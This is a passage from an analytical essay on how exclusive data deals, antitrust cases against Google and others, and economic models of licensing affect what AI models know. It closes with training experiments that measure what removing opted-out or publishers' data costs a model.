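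American courts often ask whether consumers are worse off, and many people like AI Overviews. In a survey the article cites, 70.6% thought Google Search was as good as before or better, and only 36.6% would turn the summaries off. Singh and Scott Morton reply that harm to suppliers is enough in a monopsony case. They rely on a 2002 pay phone case in which a federal appeals court accepted harm to the owners of the phones' locations without proof that callers were harmed. They also expect readers to be worse off eventually, because publishers with less income will do less reporting.

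That last prediction matters most for what models cover. The tie alone broadens the coverage of Google's models without reducing that of its rivals' models. But if it puts publishers out of business, no model will include the reporting they would have done, and the models' combined coverage will fall.

The legal argument has some gaps. The trial court found that Google had monopoly power in search. Singh and Scott Morton infer from this that Google also has monopsony power over publishers, which is reasonable, but the court did not rule on that point. They also acknowledge that courts rarely side with plaintiffs in cases that weigh a practice's harms against its benefits. Judges dismissed 97% of such cases at the first stage between 1999 and 2009. Google's recent deals with CNN and other publishers also make it harder to argue that the tie has removed every reason for Google to pay, though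 it might pay more without the tie.

When the European Commission began to investigate, Google told reporters that the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever", according to Fortune (2025). Google made more specific arguments to the British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which records them in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). It objected that publishers with separate controls could free-ride by staying in AI answers to get traffic while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. It also warned that the proposed rules could place it "under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals".

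The second point is correct but incomplete. The British rules bind only Google, but Google's rivals don't run a search engine that publishers depend on. The free-riding argument would be stronger if publishers had agreed to the exchange.

### Proceedings in Britain, Europe and the United States

Britain has gone furthest on publishers' content. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI while remaining in search. The order covers the use of pages in answers and in training, including fine-tuning (later training to adapt a model to particular tasks). Google may not demote a site in search for refusing. It has until early March 2027 to comply and must report every six months for the first year. Google began testing an opt-out control with some British media sites on the day of the order and plans to offer it worldwide,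 according to Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out* (2026).

Some limits of the CMA's requirements affect what Google's models will know. The CMA says Google need not remove anything a model has already learned, and can still train on a publisher's articles if they appear in an open-source dataset. The CMA also declined to require separate controls for training and for answers, so a publisher can't use the controls to sell its articles for one use and refuse the other. It considered making Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, as several publishers' groups wanted, but decided better controls would cost less.

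Publishers may not use their new freedom much. Several told the CMA that AI Overviews are now so prominent that staying out of them would hurt too much. If many do leave and also refuse to let other developers use their content, Google's models will become narrower and more like their competitors', and the models together will cover less. If publishers instead use the threat of leaving to get paid, Google's models will stay as broad, but Google will pay more for the content. The CMA expects bargaining to improve, and has left open the possibility of rules on payment.

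The European Commission has two separate matters under way. One is an antitrust case about both publishers' pages and YouTube videos, announced in December 2025 in *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*. The Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on the people who make the content, and whether Google's privileged access to that content puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage. The claim of unfair terms may be easier to win in Europe than in America because, as Singh and Scott Morton explain, EU law forbids a dominant company from exploiting its suppliers even when it excludes no competitor. Such investigations have no legal deadline.

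The Commission has also ordered Google to share search data with competitors under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. When it opened the proceedings in January 2026, it planned to consider whether AI chatbot providers should qualify for the data. Google has appealed, objecting that the order would make it share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization", as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*. The privacy problem is real because a rare query can identify the person who typed it, but rare queries are also the ones a smaller search engine most needs help with. Britain's more modest rule lets users move their own search data to authorised third parties, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google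 Search*.

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he ordered it to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors. He also banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, the Chrome browser and Gemini. Those contracts determine which products come installed on phones, so ending them doesn't directly give competitors access to any data. Mehta declined to make Google offer publishers the opt-out from AI they had hoped for.

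Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central argument, that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The enforcers want to end the payments that Google may still make to Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to schedule arguments as soon as 9 December 2026. Google has also complained to the trial court that enforcers are demanding more than the existing order requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

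The publisher Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, and the education company Chegg have therefore filed their own suits against Google, on theories similar to Scott Morton's.

If the American and European orders stand, other developers should get better at finding web pages, but they would not gain the right to train on YouTube videos or on articles from publishers that block them.

### Legal databases

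American court decisions are in the public domain, but the notes that legal publishers add to them are not. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of each point of law in a decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that was building an AI research tool, asked to license Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

Ross then bought about 25,000 sets of questions and answers from LegalEase, a company whose lawyers had used Westlaw's headnotes as a guide. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed the following January, blaming the cost of the suit. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He rejected its defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, largely because Ross meant to compete with Westlaw. Ross appealed, and the Third Circuit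 heard arguments in December 2025.

This is a clearer case of exclusion than any of the others, because the owner refused a named competitor and then sued when the competitor got the material indirectly. But it has little to do with breadth of knowledge. Ross's tool returned passages from court decisions that anyone may read, rather than writing its own answers. The headnotes helped it match a question to the right passage. A developer without them has access to the same law but may be worse at finding it.

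Ownership can also restrict the use of court decisions themselves for a time. Harvard Law School's library scanned nearly 40 million pages of decisions with money from Ravel Law, a start-up that received commercial rights in return. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, bought Ravel in 2017. The limits on bulk commercial use ended only in 2024, when Harvard released all 6.7 million cases.

Legal publishers and AI companies have since been combining. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, which made an AI assistant for lawyers, for $650 million in 2023. In 2025 Clio, which sells software to law firms, bought the legal database vLex for $1 billion. The vLex group includes Fastcase, an American database that had licensed its data to Alexi, a small AI company. Within weeks of the purchase, Fastcase sued Alexi, alleging that Alexi had used data licensed for internal research to build a competing product.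 Alexi disputes this and sees the suit as an attempt to remove a competitor.

LexisNexis has been more willing to share. In 2025 it agreed to supply case law and its citation service to the legal AI company Harvey, though its parent company's venture fund owns part of Harvey. Few independent tests compare these products, so it isn't clear how much the databases improve the answers.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

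Meta's purchase of part of Scale AI raised a different problem, because Scale supplied Meta's competitors. Scale hires people to label data and write examples for training AI models. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its own AI work. Other developers worried that Meta would see their plans, since an order for training data reveals what a company wants its next model to do.

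Google was Scale's largest customer and had expected to spend about $200 million there in 2025. Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, although it said it had begun doing so before the deal. Competing suppliers such as Labelbox and Handshake reported a surge in demand, and in July Scale laid off 14% of its staff. Even Meta's own researchers kept buying from two of Scale's competitors, Surge and Mercor, according to TechCrunch.

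Scale had not turned other developers away, although Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count its deal with Meta as exclusive. The developers left, and they probably lost some time and money but no knowledge. Suppliers make this kind of data to order, so a customer can take the same instructions elsewhere. An archive is harder to replace. If Meta had bought the Associated Press and closed its archive to others, Google could not have hired another company to recreate fifty years of election reporting.

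## When economic theory predicts exclusive sale

Meta and Google could both train models on the same fifty years of election reporting without leaving less of it for each other. Economists call such a good nonrival. Shutting a developer out of data wastes a possible use of it, but *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) explains why owners might do so anyway.

Their example is software that diagnoses skin cancer from images. If each hospital trains a program on its own patients' images, every program learns from a small sample. If competing programs could all train on images from the whole country, each would improve, and every hospital would still have its own images. But a hospital that sells its images may help a competitor overtake it, so it may prefer to hoard them.

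In the simplest version of their model, $N$ firms each make a product with workers and data, and each firm's output is

$$Y = \left(\left[\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\tilde{x}N\right]^{\eta}\nu\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\eta}}$$

Here $\nu$ is the number of workers per firm, $\eta$ measures how useful data is, and $\alpha$ is the weight of a firm's own data. The firm can use a share $x$ of its own data and a share $\tilde{x}$ of everyone else's. Suppose there are ten firms, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.1 and each firm uses all its own data. Going from no sharing to full sharing raises the term in square brackets from 0.5 to 5.5 and increases each firm's output by about 30%.

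The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* points out that such conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The definition matters here because two developers can use the same archive at once, which makes the data nonrival, but each usually profits less from it if the other has it too. The size of that drop in profit determines whether the owner will sell to both.

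### One buyer or two

Suppose a data owner can sell to either or both of two identical developers. Let π(1,0) be a developer's profit when only it has the data, π(0,1) its profit when only its rival has the data, and π(1,1) its profit when both do, all before paying the owner.

A developer that refuses an exclusive licence can expect its rival to take it. It will therefore pay up to π(1,0) − π(0,1). If the owner offers the data to both, each will pay up to π(1,1) − π(0,1) to avoid being the only one without it. The owner earns more from a single buyer when

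$$\pi(1,0) - \pi(0,1) > 2\left[\pi(1,1) - \pi(0,1)\right],$$

which simplifies to

$$\pi(1,0) + \pi(0,1) > 2\pi(1,1).$$

The left side is the two developers' combined profit when one of them has the data, and the right side is their combined profit when both do. So the owner chooses whichever arrangement gives the higher combined profit.

| Data | π(1,0) | π(0,1) | π(1,1) | Most that one buyer pays | Most that two buyers pay in total | Owner sells to |
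|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical archive | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | One developer |
| Recipe collection | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 | Both developers |

The medical archive in this invented example is so important to doctors that most will use whichever assistant has it. If both assistants have it, they have to compete on price, and each earns only half of what a sole holder would. The recipe collection makes an assistant somewhat more useful, but few people would switch assistants to get it. A developer with the recipes gains only 1 if its rival lacks them, while the rival loses 3.

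The owner ignores what users gain when choosing how to sell. Exclusive sale of the medical archive raises the developers' combined profit from 10 to 12. If a second sale would benefit doctors by more than 2, exclusivity leaves the owner, the developers and the doctors worse off as a group, even though the owner earns the most from it.

The same condition applies to a company that owns the data and builds a model. If it keeps the medical archive to itself, it earns 10. If it sells to its rival, it earns 5 from its own product and at most 3 from the sale, so it keeps the archive. With the recipes, it would earn 8 by keeping them and 10 by selling. In this simple setting, owning both the data and a model doesn't make a company more likely to exclude its rival. That is a reason to ask what kind of data a company like xAI holds before assuming it will never sell.

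These results assume that the owner knows what the data is worth to each developer, sets the price, and charges a fixed sum, and that neither developer can learn the same facts elsewhere. If the owner charged for each use instead, both developers would have a reason to keep their own prices up, so selling to both could earn more than the table suggests. With more than two developers, exclusive sale may or may not earn the most, because a developer may lose more by being the only one without a source than by being one of many without it.

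The owner must also be able to commit to selling only once. After it sells the medical archive to one developer for 8, the other would still pay up to 3 for a copy that costs almost nothing to make. A first buyer that expected this second sale would offer only 3, so the owner needs an enforceable contract to earn the 8. Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers who own their data can't make such a commitment, which is partly why consumer ownership leads to wide sharing in their model.

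Most known licences look more like the recipe collection. That makes sense for news, because rivals can quickly report the same events and few people choose an assistant for one newspaper. A specialist archive is a better candidate for exclusive sale if it determines which product a profession buys. As in the earlier example of 120 facts, an exclusive sale would narrow one model's coverage and make the two models differ without reducing their combined coverage.

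### Owners that share for nothing, or pay to share

Some owners may want a competitor to have their data even if the competitor pays nothing. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* models a large company that dominates one market and enters another, where a specialist already sells a similar product. The large company can use data from either market to improve its products in both. If the specialist shares its data, every sale it makes improves the large company's main product, so the large company has less reason to take those sales and competes less hard.

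Both companies earn more in this model, but customers can be worse off because the companies invest less in quality and compete less on price. One of the paper's examples is Mobvoi, which makes smartwatches that compete with Google's and requires its users to let Google access their data. The result assumes that data from one market improves the other product only moderately. It also fits a device maker that produces a stream of new data better than it fits a publisher selling an old archive.

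The data owner could even pay the developer. In one game, a content company first chooses how much data to share with an AI platform, and the platform then chooses how much to buy from outside experts. Under some conditions, the content company will pay the platform to take its data, and this can leave both better off. A plausible reason is that the platform then buys less from the experts, whose work might have drawn away more of the content company's users. If so, the platform's model gets more data from the content company but less from the experts, and its knowledge could become broader or narrower.

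### Paying to raise rivals' costs

A developer can exclude others without an exclusive licence by paying for data that would otherwise be free, if its payment means that everyone else has to pay too. The law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive acquiescence" in a 2025 symposium on AI licensing in the online publication ProMarket.

Their argument depends on fair use. American courts consider, among other things, whether copying harms the market for the original work. They increasingly count lost licence fees as harm if a market for such licences exists or is developing. No market for AI training licences existed when the first lawsuits began in 2022, and Lemley and Noti-Victor think this helped AI companies win the first two fair use rulings on generative AI. Each new licensing deal weakens the fair use defence. OpenAI and a few others have already trained models without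 paying, but later start-ups must either buy licences from the beginning or take a greater risk in court.

Suppose a set of licences costs $50 million a year. A new competitor would take $80 million of an established developer's annual profit and expects to earn $40 million before paying for data. If the established developer's payments set a precedent, the competitor stays out, and the established developer is $30 million better off than if nobody had to pay. The result is de facto exclusivity, even if the publishers offer everyone the same terms. The licensed models would be broader and more alike, and any surviving unlicensed models would be narrower.

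Lemley and Noti-Victor support the theory by pointing out that AI companies bought licences from owners who had not sued, even though this undermined their defence in the more than 40 copyright suits they were fighting. But many of these purchases can be explained more simply as payments for something other than permission to train. Sag (2025) notes in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and could not sue for infringement, so Google and OpenAI were probably paying for reliable access. News publishers also sell access to paywalled articles and permission to summarise them in answers. A company can pay for those things without conceding that training requires a licence.

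Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that intent is hard to prove and that a company may settle just to end uncertainty. They want judges to examine settlements for harm to competitors and to give private licensing deals little weight when deciding what counts as fair use. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases, and giving licences less weight would help those clients. It would also help start-ups but hurt publishers that hope to sell training rights.

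The copyright blog Copyhype replies that data is expensive even without licences because developers have to collect and clean it, which already favours large companies. Its example is Anthropic, which hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Court documents show that Anthropic wanted a collection of professionally edited text that its competitors wouldn't have. If a developer can get exclusive data by scanning books that anyone can buy, letting developers train without paying for licences would remove only part of the advantage that rich companies have.

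### The digital enclosure loop

García, another contributor to the symposium, is more worried about companies that own content, an audience and a link to an AI developer. García imagines a streaming company that keeps its films exclusive to attract subscribers and tracks what they watch. Its AI partner trains a model on the films and viewing data, and uses it to improve recommendations and subtitles. The better service attracts more subscribers, who produce more viewing data. García calls this a "digital enclosure loop".

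The loop is plausible, but it mainly improves the streaming service. Viewing records help predict which film a person will choose next and add little to a model's knowledge of the world. García also describes OpenAI's deals with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp as exclusive, although all three have sold data to other developers. The argument works better for companies that keep their data to themselves, as X now largely does.

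Peukert predicts a similar outcome even without exclusive contracts. Negotiating and auditing large licences takes specialised staff, so big developers will tend to deal with big publishers, and small companies on both sides will fall behind. Peukert adds that a developer can't rely on an old archive, because data loses value as the world changes. In an experiment by Peukert and colleagues, personalised news recommendations lost all their advantage in clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on what users had read. Clicks on news are an extreme case, and an archive of court decisions or chemistry would age much more slowly. But a start-up with an old web crawl would struggle with current events.

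### The originality penalty

A powerful buyer can also reduce the amount of new knowledge that people produce. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which one developer buys content from many creators. Each work answers some question imperfectly. It contains an individual error, which the creator can reduce with effort, and some share of a common error, such as a fashion or a prejudice. The most original creators' work contains the least of the common error.

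If effort $h$ costs a creator $ch^2/2$, the developer has to offer $ch$ per unit to get that much effort, and pays $ch^2$ in total. One more unit of effort costs the creator only $ch$, but it costs the developer about $2ch$, because the developer must also raise the price on all the other units.

Each unit of effort $h$ from a completely original creator adds 1 to the model's precision, which is the inverse of the variance of its error. The developer buys effort until $2ch = 1$, but the best outcome for society would be to continue until $ch = 1$, so the creator makes half the ideal effort. Imitators in a large crowd mostly repeat one another, and the value of more effort from them falls with roughly the square of the effort they have already made. The developer then stops where $h^3$ is half its ideal value. The cube root of one half is about 0.79, so imitators make about 79% of the ideal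 effort.

Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty. Original creators may get a higher price than imitators, but their price falls furthest short of what would bring out the ideal effort. Strong copyright doesn't solve this, because it gives creators something to sell without giving them a second buyer. Free use of all content is worse in the model, since creators who are paid nothing do no work.

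The penalty should be smaller where several developers want the same work, as they do with Associated Press reports, because a creator can refuse a low offer. The model also largely leaves out the money that most creators earn from readers. The 50% and 79% figures come from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a real market. The model fits best where a specialist depends on one developer for most of their income. If such specialists produce less, combined coverage falls.

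A second version of the model follows the market over time. As AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. Additional similar work is worth little, so the developer lowers the price it pays, and original creators may leave. After that, even an unlimited supply of similar work can't raise the AI model's precision above a fixed ceiling. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision".

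The curse depends on the developer paying everyone the same price and caring only about immediate profit. The paper acknowledges that original creators would have no reason to leave if the developer could identify them and pay them more. Developers already pay some experts separately to write training material, so assuming a uniform price seems too pessimistic for that part of the market, although it could be realistic for bulk purchases of web text.

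### Whether data is a barrier to entry

Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, reject the idea that closed data protects large developers. They work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. They treat data as a capital cost like any other, and they count a cost as a barrier to entry only if it keeps competitors out in a way that leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would.

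New developers can raise money, license data or collect it from the web. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had models that surpassed the original version, according to research that Abbott and Marar cite. OpenAI had overtaken Google and Meta even though they held far more data about users. Abbott and Marar conclude that better algorithms and products matter more than having a lot of data.

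This is good evidence that closed data has not prevented competition between developers, but it doesn't show how much knowledge their models contain. All 17 laboratories could have beaten GPT-4 on general tests even if they all lacked the same medical archive. They also trained their models partly on text collected before many websites blocked crawlers, so a company starting today faces different conditions.

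Abbott and Marar also argue that owners have an incentive to sell to large and small developers alike, which is true of the recipe collection but not the medical archive. They add that the right data matters more than the amount. For example, a face-recognition system learns more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million of one race or sex. That helps a small developer that can find the right data, but it also means that if one party controls the only good source for a specialist task, rivals can't make up for lacking it by using more data from elsewhere.

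The German think tank cep reached a more mixed conclusion. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) revisited cep's 2024 warnings and found that concerns about competition between models had "significantly reduced". Anthropic had become a leader in coding, and open models from companies such as DeepSeek had become serious alternatives. Concern about training data had risen modestly because large developers had obtained preferential access to some premium content, but Küsters and Kullas still considered data a smaller problem than computing power.

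Küsters and Kullas expect synthetic data, which models generate, to reduce the need for licences. DeepSeek used about 600,000 synthetic reasoning examples to improve its R1 model, especially in mathematics and coding. This method works well where a program can check the answer, but a model can't learn from it what a closed newspaper archive reported about a town council in 1987.

More competition between models also does little for people who never switch. Küsters and Kullas cite an analysis of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in which closed models accounted for 80% of use, though they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Abbott and Marar report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which both ran on OpenAI's models, together had 73.9% of the chatbot market in December 2025. When most people use one developer's models, how much those models cover matters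 more to them than how much all the available models cover together.

### Licensing at internet scale

Sag doubts that licences could ever supply enough text to train a leading language model. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, and a model trained on that text would reflect only one newspaper's style and interests. Only a few publishers and platforms own enough material to make negotiation worthwhile. Most of the web belongs to people whose individual contributions are worth almost nothing to a developer.

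Publishers' advocates reply that a developer could license professional work from a manageable number of publishers and treat the rest of the web separately, so it wouldn't need a contract with everyone who has posted a comment. This seems feasible for large developers, but it doesn't answer Sag's objection. The rest of the web supplies most of the text, and somebody still has to decide whether developers may use it for free.

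Counting tokens also understates what a small source can contribute. Removing one local newspaper from 15 trillion tokens of training data would hardly change a model's general ability, but that newspaper may be the only source for thousands of facts. An exclusive licence to retrieve from a small archive could therefore noticeably improve a model's answers without changing its general test scores.

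Models would probably be much narrower if courts required permission for all training, especially models from companies that can't afford big licences. If courts instead let developers train freely on anything they can lawfully reach, exclusivity would matter mainly for material behind paywalls, blocks and log-in screens.

### Remedies and their problems

García proposes a compulsory licence that would apply only after an exclusive deal had lasted about six months. Any developer could then use the content at a rate set by law, and the owner couldn't refuse. The rate would be less attractive to owners than a normal private price, to discourage them from making exclusive deals.

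The medical archive shows how this might work. If the profits in the table are annual and the deal lasts five years, exclusivity earns the owner 40 without the new law, and selling to both developers earns 30. With the law, an exclusive sale earns the owner 4 in the first six months. If the legal rate is 2 a year from each developer, the owner earns another 18 over the remaining four and a half years. The total is 22, so the owner would earn more by selling to both from the beginning.

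The main objection is that García's licence would rarely apply. Few known deals are exclusive, and a company that trains on its own data may have no deal. A $50 million licence open to everyone wouldn't trigger the law either, even if only two developers could afford it. Where the law did apply, it would reduce the owner's income, in this example from 40 to 30, and some archives might not be worth maintaining for less.

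Peukert's statutory licence would cover much more. Developers would pay a regulated fee and could then train on copyrighted web material on equal terms. Larger companies would pay a greater share. A public body would review the rates, and existing copyright collecting societies would distribute the money. Like a successful collective licence, this would make models broader and more alike. Peukert expects critics to say it would discourage private deals, and answers that a patchwork of exclusive deals would be worse.

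Distributing the money is a harder problem. Sag compares such schemes with ASCAP, an American society that collects royalties for songwriters. ASCAP has data on which songs people play, but no one can yet reliably trace which texts contributed to a model's answer. If such a scheme divided $1 billion equally among 100 million claimants, each would get $10, which is below the $100 minimum for an ASCAP cheque. Equal division also wouldn't reward originality, because someone who wrote an investigation would get the same as someone who wrote a restaurant review.

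A narrower proposal would create a fallback licence only for content that is useful for training, likely to disappear without payment, and too costly to license through ordinary negotiation. A specialist forum for audio engineers might qualify, but the New York Times would not, because it can negotiate for itself. Owners could still opt out. The licence would target withdrawal, the arrangement that reduces combined coverage, and leave most exclusive deals alone. But an official would have to judge which sites were at risk, and some sites might close their pages just to qualify. The price would also be hard to set, because the forum would leave anyway if it were too low.

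Dai and colleagues would instead have an intermediary bargain for creators as a group, combining a price per unit of effort with a fixed payment or deduction. Suppose a creator is completely original, with $c = 1$, and the intermediary has no costs of its own. Without the intermediary, the creator puts in half a unit of effort and is paid 0.25. The effort costs the creator 0.125, leaving a gain of 0.125, while the developer gains 0.25.

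The intermediary offers the creator 1 per unit, enough to get a full unit of effort, and deducts a fixed 0.25. The creator receives 0.75, spends 0.5 and gains 0.25, twice as much as before. The developer gets work worth 1 for 0.75, so it still gains 0.25. Without the deduction, the developer would pay the creator the work's full value and have no reason to take part.

The intermediary can do this only if it knows how original each creator is and how much effort they made. Dai and colleagues assume it does, and admit that getting this information is a central difficulty. A group that sets prices for competing creators would probably also need an exemption from antitrust law.

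It would also need buyers. More than 1,500 media organisations had endorsed the RSL standard by December 2025, according to the IEA, a British free-market think tank, but these were mostly potential sellers. Digiday has questioned whether content marketplaces can grow if Google stays out. Google has since made direct deals with CNN and other publishers, and a developer that can choose which publishers to deal with has little reason to help them bargain together.

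## Training experiments that leave out one body of data

A developer deciding what to pay for an archive needs to know how much worse its model would be without it. The most direct way to find out is to train two models identically, except that only one is trained on the archive, and then test both. This is expensive because every comparison needs at least two training runs, so most published experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones.

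These experiments measure how leaving out data changes the breadth of a single model's knowledge. Most also remove the work of many owners at once, so they are better evidence about a general withdrawal of work by its owners than about one exclusive licence.

### Websites that opt out

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested what a developer loses by obeying robots.txt. From FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, they removed the sites that disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the corpus by 8%, with news, science and health sites losing the most pages. They then trained one model on the full corpus and one on the reduced corpus. Each model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

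The model trained with the opted-out sites averaged 42.5% on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained without them averaged 42.8%. A third model, which also lacked the sites of 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%. Fan and colleagues conclude that a model loses almost no general knowledge when its developer obeys opt-outs, and that newspaper articles may matter less than people expect.

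The averages rule out a large loss of general ability, but they could easily miss a modest loss of knowledge. The model trained without the opted-out sites has the higher average only because of Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, on which it scored 57.5% and the other model scored 52.2%. Excluding Winogrande, its average is 41.1%, compared with 41.4% for the other model. On another of the ten tests, where each question has five options, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing.

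The model without the opted-out sites did worse on some narrower tests, which covered facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and resisting false claims written to mislead it. To test medical knowledge, Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allow crawling and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without medical sites that block crawling, such as WebMD and the JAMA Network. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%.

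Leaving out blocked news sites made no such difference to performance on questions based on Reuters articles. But the news sites in this experiment held only about a billion tokens, a tenth as many as the medical sites, so leaving them out was less likely to have a measurable effect.

Fan and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of leaving out a single owner's data when they gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in New York Times articles. The model trained with the opted-out sites, including the Times, got 28.9% right, and the model trained without them got 27.5%. They interpret the gap as a loss of specific knowledge, but guessing would score 25%, and a difference of 1.4 points on 1,000 questions could easily be luck. A model trained without the opted-out sites but on 17 times as much text scored 30.2%, so for a model this small, more text from other sources helped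 at least as much as including the Times.

The filter also missed a lot of Times text. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents in the corpus shared a run of 50 words with a Times page. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, largely because blogs and other sites had republished the articles.

### Why rare facts suffer most

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and one archive is the only source for the answers to five of them. A historian who needs those five facts would notice immediately if a model trained without the archive didn't know them, but missing all five would lower the model's score by only half a percentage point, which is less than the random variation between two training runs.

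*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) shows that the facts most at risk are those that appear in few training documents. Models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. The relationship was causal as well as correlational, and it held for models of up to 176 billion weights.

It also estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rarely mentioned facts. That now looks too pessimistic for facts in Wikipedia, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode nearly all of those that Calderon and colleagues tested. The same may not be true of facts in a closed archive, because few sites copy such archives, while many copy Wikipedia.

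Suppose an owner published 20 of the 1,000 documents that mention one fact and four of the five that mention another. If the owner withdraws its documents from the training data, 980 remain for the first fact and one for the second. Gaber and colleagues found that each further mention of a fact adds less to a model's recall of it, so a model trained on the remaining documents will probably still recall the first fact but may well fail to recall the second.

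Later experiments changed the training text directly. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed documents relevant to particular facts. Models consistently learned the facts better when documents were added and worse when they were removed, but neither change was certain to work.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) separated the effect of losing evidence from the effect of losing text in general. Removing Persian text about the subjects of the test questions, 8.5% of the Persian tokens, lowered accuracy on those questions. Removing 7.8% of the tokens at random, while keeping the evidence, hardly changed it. Fan and colleagues' removal of 8% may likewise have seemed harmless because little of the removed text was the only evidence for anything on the tests.

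A good test of one owner's archive would therefore separate questions about facts found only in that archive from questions about facts that other sources share. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design, although its purpose is to let developers delete sources from a finished model. It trained a billion-weight model on Wikipedia, assigned parts of the model to each of about six million articles, and tested the removal of single articles. Its questions distinguish between what the model learned from one article and what it could infer from others. The same method could measure what a newspaper adds, if a developer had permission to train on it.

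### Norwegian books and newspapers

Fewer people write in Norwegian than in English, so a Norwegian publisher's work is probably harder to replace. Norway's culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what such work adds to a language model, to help the government design a scheme to compensate authors. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 models of 7 billion weights each with the publishers' consent.

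Their smaller corpus had 40 billion words, mostly from the web. The larger one had 82 billion, including 18 billion from publishers' books and 9 billion from their newspapers. The main models trained on about 260 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller corpus about three times and the larger one about twice. Two started from scratch and two from the weights of Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. The total in the table adds up scores for nine skills, which the researchers tested with 28 tasks.

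| Starting point | Publishers' works | Total score | World knowledge | Norwegian language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | No | 414.0 | 41.1 | 38.3 |
| Scratch | Yes | 441.8 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 480.3 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 483.0 | 51.5 | 48.5 |

For the models trained from scratch, the larger corpus raised the total score by 6.7%. World knowledge rose by only 2.3 points, while skill in Norwegian rose by more than nine. These gains don't all come from the publishers' text, because the larger corpus also had about 15 billion more words of web text, computer code and other material. The researchers had added foreign text to keep the balance of languages the same.

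They also gave the model trained on the smaller corpus extra training on different kinds of publishers' work. Newspapers raised its total score by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. Its world knowledge score hardly changed, rising from 41.1 to 41.6 with newspapers and staying at 41.1 with nonfiction. The newspapers mostly improved the model's Norwegian and translation. Some of that improvement may come from the extra training itself, since no model got the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

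The study is therefore good evidence that training on publishers' work helps a model write Norwegian, but weaker evidence that it helps a model know more. The knowledge tests cover general science and quiz questions, so they probably miss most of what a regional newspaper reports.

Starting from Mistral's weights reduced the overall gain to 0.6%, and world knowledge fell slightly. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on a huge amount of text may gain little from more. If so, the publishers have little of value to withhold from a large developer. They also suggest that Mistral may already have trained on similar material, which outsiders can't check because its corpus is secret. In that case, the publishers' work is valuable but some developers already have it.

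During the project, some rights holders saw the results and objected to the planned release of models trained on their newspapers, which the smaller corpus had included under an older agreement. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained again, and the average scores again showed no clear loss. This smaller removal is closer to the case of one excluded owner.

### Training only on openly licensed text

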